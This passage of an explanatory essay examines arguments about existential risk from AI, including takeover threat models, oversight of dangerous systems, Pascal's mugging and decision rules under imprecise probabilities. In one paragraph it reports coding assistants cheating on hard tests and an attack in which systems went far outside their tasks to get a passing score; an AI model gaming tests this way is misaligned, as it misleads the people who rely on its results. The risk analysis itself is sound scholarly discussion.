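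Part of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith may come from such a difference in meaning. Soares says he uses "agentic planning" in a weaker sense than Carlsmith does. He thinks any AI that can design something to carry out a specific behaviour in the real world is already planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this, as long as the planning is the kind that would lead to power-seeking.

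The weaker reading can't explain most of the gap. Soares's overall probability is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Soares's higher credence that the systems will be feasible accounts for a factor of only 1.3, while his higher credences in the two premises about danger account for a factor of about 13. A weaker definition should have made those two premises harder to believe.

Another part of Soares's definition, that the relevant AI systems are more like alien minds than like extensions of a human's will, might have the opposite effect. Carlsmith objects that the definition should not settle in advance whether the systems will do what people want. If it excluded every obedient system, the premise that alignment is difficult would be nearly true by definition. Soares probably meant something narrower, since his examples of what it excludes are emulated human brains and genetically engineered people.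 Most of the disagreement seems to be about what will happen rather than about the definition. Soares expects AI abilities to improve in sudden jumps, whereas Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give people a good deal of warning.

### Replacing a specific description with a vague one

An argument can use a word consistently and still go wrong if a later step ignores information given earlier. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a blog post, gives a deliberately silly example. You are about to meet someone and wonder how many children they have, which must be a whole number between zero and about four billion. Nearly all such numbers are greater than a million, so the argument concludes that the person probably has more than a million children.

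The post calls this error diagnostic dilution. If we know that something is an S, and every S is also a G, we should ask how likely S's are to be dangerous. Asking about G's in general ignores some of what we know, which is harmless if that information makes no difference. For example, practising doctors can prescribe medicines, so a practising doctor can probably prescribe a weight-loss drug. But the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for vets, who can also prescribe medicines.

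The post criticises *The Problem*, a statement of the case for AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives a self-described caricature of MIRI's argument, in which an AI system builds football stadiums without human help. The system deals with unreliable suppliers and negotiates with planners, so it is goal-directed. Goal-directed systems often try to eliminate anyone who threatens their goals, so this one probably will too. But we inferred that the system was goal-directed by imagining what building a stadium involves, and that does not include eliminating anyone.

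"Goal-directed" can mean the same thing in both steps, so the test for equivocation would not catch this error. The error is easy to make with vague words because they cover many different things.

One reader replied that if nearly all goal-directed systems are dangerous, stadium builders can be an exception only if they are rare:

P(S | G) ≤ P(safe | G) / P(safe | S)

If 1% of goal-directed systems are safe, for example, and half of stadium builders are, then stadium builders make up at most 2% of goal-directed systems. The reader thought that systems that carry out long, complicated tasks are typical of goal-directed systems. The writer replied that systems that do any particular list of tasks would be a tiny part of the class, so they could easily be exceptional. Both are guessing, because nobody has said how to count the possible systems.

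Other readers objected that training might give the system a different goal from the one its developers intended, or that the danger comes from tasks with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible from a stadium. Both are reasonable ways to repair the argument, but they are extra premises that anyone making the argument has to state and support.

The post finds only weak evidence for one such premise, that clever systems with some features of goal-directed agents will tend to develop the rest. Coding assistants sometimes cheat on hard tests, but the writer had never seen one try to persuade users to ask for easier work. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that systems will go far outside their tasks to get a passing score, though it does not show that they would eliminate people.

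### Multiplying the ways that protection could fail

Critics of an argument for catastrophe often say that it tells a very specific and speculative story. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this complaint around by asking how humanity will survive. They consider four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
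- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** Some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, estimating each on the supposition that the earlier protections have already failed. They work out what several imaginary people should believe:

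| Person | Chance that each protection works, in the order above | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

They think each protection faces serious difficulties, which makes the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and puts the risk at 5% or more. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk below 5%.

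These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, and they count humanity as destroyed if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems merely take political control.

Asking about survival makes optimists defend their assumptions, but the calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's. In each survival story, one step towards catastrophe doesn't happen, so dividing the stories further can still lower the estimated risk. If someone split oversight into detecting dangerous systems and disabling them, and carelessly gave each a 50% chance of saving humanity, the moderate optimist's risk would fall to about 3%. But oversight requires both detecting and disabling to work, so splitting it should not lower the estimate.

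The word "goals" appears only in the last two stories. On a demanding reading of that word, powerful AI systems might have no goals, in which case their goals could not be what prevents them from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues also state the alignment story as the claim that destroying humanity would not promote the systems' goals, which is trivially true if the systems have none. They allow readers to add survival stories, and anyone who takes the demanding reading seriously should make sure that one of the stories covers systems without goals.

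In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc thinks that Cappelen and colleagues make a weak case against the alignment story. They argue that AI workers will pursue long-term goals that benefit some people over others, and so will come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that the same is true of nation-states, and that to show nation-states will destroy humanity, one would still have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Much like Thorstad, he responds to the argument from instrumental convergence by distinguishing wanting some power from wanting it at humanity's expense.

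If Svarc's arguments persuaded the moderate optimist to put the chance of alignment at 90% instead of 50%, the estimated risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. Svarc claims only that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown such confidence to be unreasonable.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the argument that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The catastrophe could happen whether or not the argument is sound, so we add the two possibilities:

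P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The rule for the probability that two claims are both true then gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

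A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues recommend considering separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one type of lithium. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they had predicted.

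Calculation errors are common too. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* contains at least two. For someone who gives each protection a 5% to 25% chance of working, it puts the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also states that the strong optimist considers *survival* 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, when in fact the pessimist considers *destruction* 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. Neither error affects the main conclusion.

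Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate close to zero should raise it, because nearly every alternative is higher. Likewise, doubt about an argument that catastrophe is almost certain should lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

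### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year.

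That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument also had a gap. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets, all observers would live on planets that had survived, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the gap did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

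The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised fears that it would make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for thinking it safe changed several times. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that this one might, under certain assumptions. According to a 2003 safety report, any black holes would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this.

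A 2008 paper combined several arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If both of these claims were wrong, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases in which the previous ones fail, which reduces the chance that the whole case is wrong.

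Ord and colleagues still thought more work was necessary. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the probability of a flawed safety case leading to disaster, P(X | not A) × P(not A), had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought this was too bold to assume without an argument.

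This is the weakest part of their case. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and for most activities 0.15% would be an absurdly high chance of destroying the Earth. They anticipate the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, and reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. That reply doesn't work for the collider, because physicists had described a way it might cause a disaster, and leaving it off carried no matching danger. So the probability needed an argument, though a fairly modest one might have been enough.

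### Applying the formula to a high risk

The same formula works for an argument that a risk is high. Suppose that an argument about AI goals, if sound, would give a 50% probability of catastrophe. You think there is a 10% chance that it is sound, and if it isn't, you put the probability of catastrophe by other routes at 1%. Then:

P(X) = 50% × 10% + 1% × 90% = 5.9%

If the argument contains an unclear word, "sound" has to mean that on at least one reading the argument is sound and its conclusion is still worrying. The 10% therefore reflects doubt about the world and about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A critic who finds an equivocation in one version should lower the figure, but not to zero if someone might still repair the argument.

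Here, 5 of the 5.9 percentage points come from the possibility that the argument is right, whereas in the collider example nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the argument there was wrong. Someone can therefore believe that the argument is probably wrong and still think it accounts for most of the danger. Each percentage point of credence in the argument adds about half a point to the total, so someone who gives it 20% instead of 10% should put the risk at 10.8%.

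Suppose someone now refutes the argument completely. The probability of catastrophe falls to 1%, not to zero, because refuting one argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. The remaining figure may also depend on why the argument failed. Other disasters involving AI become less likely too if the reason is that AI will never become very capable, but many of them are as likely as before if the reason is that capable AI systems will not have goals.

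### Catastrophes that do not require AI goals

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with an argument about AI systems that pursue goals, but nine others follow it. Misuse is the most obvious danger that doesn't depend on AI having goals. A terrorist group that wanted to cause harm could use an AI system to design a virus even if the system had no goals of its own.

Gradual disempowerment, in which humanity slowly loses control over politics and the economy, does not require anyone to intend harm. A company might let software make its investment decisions because its competitors have done so, and a government might do the same with its budget. Each decision could be sensible for the people making it, even if eventually no human can change the direction of society.

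*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, such as an open takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" risk, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. A healthier society might have survived the same event. Someone who rejects every claim about machines having goals could still find accumulative risk plausible.

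These arguments also contain unclear terms. "Losing control" could mean that people follow software's advice more often than they used to, which is likely but not catastrophic. It could also mean that they could never again take back important decisions, which would be catastrophic but is much less certain.

Estimating each danger separately and adding up the results would also be a mistake. All the dangers become more likely if AI becomes very capable, and one can lead to another, since a weakened society would be easier for terrorists or a hostile AI system to attack.

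Even so, these dangers can greatly change the value of refuting the argument about goals. If you put the other routes at 10% instead of 1%, the total is 14%, and a complete refutation lowers it only to 10%. The refutation would still be useful, but people would need to direct most of their precautions at the other routes.

### Reasoning backwards from a low risk

Many people start from the conclusion. They feel sure that the risk of catastrophe is tiny, and infer that any argument for a high risk must contain a mistake, even if they can't find it. The formula shows how confident they have to be. Since the risk from other routes cannot be negative, P(X) is at least P(X | A) × P(A), and therefore:

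P(A) ≤ P(X) / P(X | A)

If you are sure that the risk is at most 1%, and the argument would make it 50% if sound, you can give the argument at most a 2% chance of being sound. The limit is often lower, because the risk can also come from other sources. If those sources bring a 0.5% risk when the argument fails, the limit is about 1%, and if they bring a 1% risk, the limit is zero.

The same reasoning applies to a single premise. Carlsmith's credences in his last five premises multiply to about 8%. Someone who accepted those credences but put the overall risk at 1% or less would have to give the first premise, Possibility, no more than about 13%. They would have to be almost 90% confident that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, which is hard to defend now that AI agents can work on a problem for days.

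Reasoning backwards from a conclusion can be sensible. If an inventor shows you plans for a perpetual motion machine, you can be confident that they contain a mistake before you look for it, because the law of conservation of energy has survived an enormous number of tests. That confidence comes from evidence against the conclusion that doesn't depend on the inventor's argument.

Such evidence is harder to find for advanced AI. Carlsmith suspects that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out to be wrong, often for reasons nobody had discussed. He also notes that most people he talks to about AI risk are unusually worried about it, which may distort his judgement. These are good reasons to lower an estimate, and he tried to allow for them in his own. But they are much weaker than the evidence for the conservation of energy, and they probably could not justify certainty that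 the risk is below 1%.

It would also be circular to dismiss the argument because the risk is low, and then say that the risk is low because there is no good argument for it. Someone who can't honestly give the argument less than a 2% chance of being sound has to either show that it would imply less than a 50% risk even if sound, or accept that the risk is more than 1%.

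## How strong a case a grave conclusion needs

Someone who accepts that the risk is more than 1% still has to decide whether that is high enough to justify a precaution. The simplest method is to compare expected costs. In the invented example of the strong and weak kinds of AI, suppose that a precaution costs 2 units and removes the risk completely, while a catastrophe costs 100 units. The precaution is worth taking if:

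P(catastrophe) × 100 > 2

So the probability has to be above 2%. This is the break-even probability, at which the precaution costs exactly what it saves in expectation. More generally:

break-even probability = cost of precaution / (cost of catastrophe × share of risk removed)

A precaution that cost the same but removed only half of the risk would break even at 4%.

With a 10% credence in the strong kind of AI, the total risk was 1.45%. The expected loss is therefore 1.45 units, so the precaution isn't worth 2 units. It would be worth taking if the credence were above about 16%. Since the evidence allowed any credence from 2% to 40%, the expected loss could be anywhere from 0.69 to 4.3 units, and reasonable people could make opposite decisions.

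Confusion about the word "goals" could also lead to the wrong decision. Someone who mistakenly multiplied Anna's 100% by Ben's 10% would expect to lose 10 units, so they would pay up to five times the price of a precaution that neither Anna nor Ben would buy.

If a catastrophe did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2%. So the greater the harm, the less likely it has to be to justify the same precaution. Although people usually want stronger evidence for more dramatic claims, evidence too weak to justify believing a claim can still justify a precaution. For example, few people who install a smoke alarm believe that their house will burn down.

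### A low bar for taking risks seriously

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. He thinks that even well-qualified people often forget this principle in public debates about AI.

Heather Douglas argues that we expect people to consider the consequences of being wrong. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

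The same arithmetic can justify both standards. In the AI example, a false alarm loses 2 units and failing to prevent a catastrophe loses 98 more than the precaution would have, so the break-even probability is again 2%. But if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, which were seals in the booster rockets, to fail. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

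NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Even someone who gave the engineers just a one-in-ten chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure.

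Price accuses the editors of *Nature* of ignoring his principle. In a 2023 editorial, they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and they dismissed warnings about existential risk as "fearmongering narratives". Price calls such dismissiveness "little short of reckless" and argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to be nearly certain that Stuart Russell and other leading researchers were wrong.

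He accepts that major experts are on both sides, and he doesn't claim that the researchers who gave these warnings are right. But he thinks that people who want to set the risk aside have a much heavier burden of proof, because their mistake would do far more harm. He also thinks that good regulation has to deal with both present and future risks, so there is no need to choose between them.

This is a good objection to ignoring the risk, but it's less clear how much spending it justifies. Price notes that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. At that probability, the precaution in the example would save 0.00001 units in expectation and cost 2. A risk can be worth investigating even when its probability is far too low to justify paying that much to remove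 it.

The engineers also had better evidence than anyone has about superintelligent machines. They had designed the system that failed, and Feynman could cite 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Price accepts that probabilities are harder to obtain for AI but considers this a difference of degree. He argues that if doing nothing is also a choice, we have to work with rough estimates.

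### Demands for a stronger case

Thorstad thinks the people who raise the alarm have a heavy burden too. He lists signs of how seriously others now take existential risk from AI: an international summit that the British prime minister convened in 2023, more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024, which the governor later vetoed. He argues that concern on this scale should rest on a correspondingly strong argument, and he does not think leading versions of the power-seeking argument are strong enough.

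Whether such criticism should change a decision depends on how likely people thought the danger was before they heard it. Suppose Thorstad persuades everyone to halve their credence in the strong kind of AI. Someone who started at 40% would now put the total risk at 2.4%, and should still take the precaution. Someone who started at 20% would lower their estimate of the total risk from 2.4% to 1.45%, and should now reject the precaution. The argument for a risk can therefore be much weaker than its supporters think and still justify a precaution.

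Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using the probabilities at all. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works here. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as a physicist sometimes can, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster could support with a good track record.

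Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is weak evidence of how well they estimate very small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the other forecaster would score better.

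In a long tournament in 2022, forecasters tried to persuade one another about existential risks, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events. If these were estimates of the total risk in the AI example, the experts would take the precaution and the superforecasters would not.

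This shows that the estimates are unreliable, but not that the true risk is below the break-even probability of 2%. Someone who maximises expected value and rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if they refuse to name a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is about the legitimacy of government. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think people who use high estimates of AI risk to argue for restrictions must therefore justify those estimates, much as a prosecutor must prove guilt before the state can punish someone.

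### Whether the bar is for attention or restriction

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of action. Price mainly wants institutions to monitor the risk and consider it in regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose restrictions on AI development, including restrictions on releasing models that anyone can download and modify. They still recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

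Research can be justified by a much weaker case than restriction needs. Suppose a research project would cost 0.02 units and have a one-in-ten chance of finding a way to remove the whole risk at no further cost. It would break even at a risk of 0.2%, so it would be well worth funding at 1.45%, even though the 2-unit precaution would not. Thorstad's list includes both a summit and a proposed law, and a summit needs a much weaker argument. But attention given to AI risk is taken from other problems, and Thorstad points out that doubts about this risk make it relatively more attractive to work on problems such as poverty and global health.

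Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks from AI, but says it is crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. If they are right, restriction can't be justified as a precaution, however likely catastrophe is. One reader objected that people who distrust forecasts of AI risk because they are uncertain should also distrust confident forecasts about the effects of restrictions. The reader added that policies should be helpful even if the risk is high.

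The two sides also disagree about who has to justify their actions. Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of a government that wants to stop people from building something, while Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is thinking of companies that endanger everyone else. He compares them to a taxi driver who wants to jump across an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passengers, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks the passengers' permission. Häggström argues that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

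Calculating expected value cannot settle this disagreement, because the calculation has no default in favor of building or restricting. Someone who thinks people may build whatever they like until others prove it dangerous will ask the government for evidence, while someone who thinks nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their agreement will ask the companies for it.

### Pascal's mugging

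If the evidence needed to justify acting keeps shrinking as the possible harm grows, it seems anyone could justify any demand by describing a large enough harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

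In Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger has forgotten his gun and offers Pascal a deal instead. He promises to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal refuses, sensibly replying that the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers *and* will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. That is a mistake, because the mugger can now promise as much as he likes without becoming less credible. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is about 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

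Pascal could have insisted that larger promises of happiness are less credible. If the probability that a promise will be kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal better. But it's hard to show that the probability always falls that fast.

Arguments about existential risk can resemble the mugging if they count future generations. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If the 100 units in the AI example represented the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, counting 10¹⁶ lost lives instead would lower the break-even probability from 2% to about 1.6 in 100 million. At that threshold, almost any story about human extinction would be enough to justify the precaution.

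Some of Bostrom's other estimates assume that humanity could spread to other galaxies or that people could live as computer simulations. These estimates are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that leads to a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo, for example, helped to start the First World War. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) uses similar possibilities to construct a mugging in which a stranger in a pub wants a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint.

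Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply if those probabilities deserve some trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they are little more than guesses. Häggström instead avoids the problem because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, even without counting future generations.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

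Another way to resist the mugger is to ignore his offer because it is so unlikely to pay off. Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the name refers to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714 to solve a puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected value.

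The rule needs a probability threshold, and it gives strange results near that threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, we would consider a danger that would kill a thousand people if its probability were just above that, but ignore one that would kill everybody if its probability were just below.

The results also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing. But if the largest prize is big enough, every possible result is less likely than the threshold, so someone who ignored each of them would see no value in the game. Pruss thinks an amended version of the rule can deal with such cases. Any amendment also has to deal with catastrophes, because we could divide a 1% risk of extinction into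 thousands of ways for it to happen, each less likely than the threshold.

Small risks can also add up over many decisions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% probability of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. (This matches the break-even probability in the AI example only by coincidence.) Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI model. If each release had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them, and a much lower limit would only delay the problem.

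Some tiny probabilities seem worth acting on. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risks to voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but most people don't think voting to influence the result is like giving a mugger your wallet.

Rejecting the rule also has a drawback. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, describes a devil who visits you when you have one year left to live. He offers you ten years instead, with a 0.1% chance of immediate death. You accept, and he offers a hundred years for a similar small increase in the risk. Each trade looks excellent. After ten trades, you have a 99% chance of living ten billion years, but after 50,000, you have less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will otherwise die immediately.

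To avoid this result, you have to either refuse an enormous gain in some case because it carries a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of such choices either has one of these problems or recommends recklessly chasing tiny chances of enormous rewards. They describe similar problems for bad outcomes. So Nicolausian discounting isn't unreasonable merely because it has odd consequences, since every alternative has them too.

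### A poorly supported probability need not be tiny

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord concedes that the case for existential risk from AI is speculative. But he argues that a speculative case for a large risk can be more important than a robust case for a very small one, such as the risk from asteroids.

Asteroids are a good comparison because the estimated probability of a disastrous impact is low but fairly well supported. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

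Suppose the risk from an asteroid is known to be about one in a million, while the evidence in the AI example supports only a range from 0.69% to 4.3%. If we ignored every probability below one in 100,000, we would ignore the asteroid, even though we know its probability well. The rule would have no effect on the risk from AI, whose estimate we have more reason to distrust. Nicolausian discounting therefore doesn't address the main problem with an argument that depends on an unclear premise.

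Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring small probabilities. It argues that our evidence is often too imprecise to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round them down to zero. That might justify ignoring the mugger, since Pascal had no evidence that could distinguish 1 in 10 quadrillion from a probability a thousand times smaller. It would not justify ignoring the AI risk in the example, because the lowest probability the evidence allows there is 0.69%. A critic who wants to round that risk down has to explain why the range should extend almost to zero.

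A moderate probability of catastrophe that comes from mixing two meanings of "goals" deserves no more trust than the mugger's promise in Pascal's mugging. But if an estimate that avoids the word is still above the break-even probability, taking the precaution has the higher expected value, just as it would if the same probability came from thousands of recorded accidents.

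## Decision rules when the probability is a range

In the AI example, going ahead without the precaution means an expected loss of 0.69 to 4.3 units, depending on how likely the strong kind of AI is. The precaution costs 2 units. We can't use expected value to choose between the options until we pick one probability from the range. Many economists and philosophers think picking one is sometimes a mistake, and they have proposed rules that use the whole range instead. Much of this work goes back to a puzzle about coloured balls.

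### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asks you to imagine an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
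| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People often choose I over II and IV over III, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If you choose I because it has the higher expected value, you must think red is more likely than black. If you choose IV for the same reason, you must think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more likely than red.

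The two choices also break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Bets III and IV are the same as I and II, except that both now pay $100 if the ball is yellow. Adding the same payout to both bets should not affect which is better. Savage made the principle an axiom of his theory of rational choice, but he broke it when Ellsberg tested him, and he wanted to stand by his answers. The preference for known odds is also strong enough that many people still prefer to bet on red rather than yellow after someone removes one of the red balls, which makes red less likely to win.

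Some economists doubt that these choices reveal anything about rational belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet probably has an advantage. Someone who suspects that the urn is rigged can avoid the unknown colours and still have precise probabilities. But many people, including Ellsberg himself, keep to their choices after thinking them over, and he thought it out of the question to dismiss such people as irrational.

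### From the best estimate to the worst case

The simplest way to deal with a range is to find a best estimate within it and maximise expected utility. In the AI example, utility is minus the number of units lost. With a 10% credence in the strong kind of AI, the expected loss is 1.45 units, so the rule favours going ahead without the precaution. But the range alone does not establish that 10% is the best estimate. The midpoint between 2% and 40% is 21%, which gives an expected loss of about 2.5 units, so the rule would then favour taking the precaution.

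Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), analyse a rule that needs no best estimate. It gives each option *f* the value:

V(f) = the minimum of E_p[u(f)] over every probability p in the set C

Here u is utility, E_p is the expected value under p, and C is the set of probabilities the person considers. You find each option's lowest expected utility across the probabilities in C, then choose the option for which that figure is highest. The rule fits the common choices about the urn. It favors bet I, which has a one-third chance of winning, over bet II, which might have none, and bet IV, which has a two-thirds chance, over bet III, which might have only one-third. In the AI example, going ahead could have an expected loss of 4.3 units, so the rule favors taking the precaution, and would even if it cost 4.2.

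Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their worst *expectation*, not their worst outcome. Ranking by worst outcome is a simpler rule called maximin, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends for some precautions under strict conditions. The worst outcome of going ahead is a catastrophe with a loss of 100 units, so someone using maximin would accept a certain loss of 99 units to avoid it, however unlikely it was. Maximin can't explain the choices about the urn, because all four bets have the same worst outcome, winning nothing.

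Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if following maxmin expected utility. The most important axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Suppose you like a bet on black exactly as much as a bet on yellow. Half of each bet would pay $50 whenever the ball isn't red, which you know has a two-thirds chance. The mixture removes the uncertainty about the odds, so it seems reasonable to like it at least as much as either bet.

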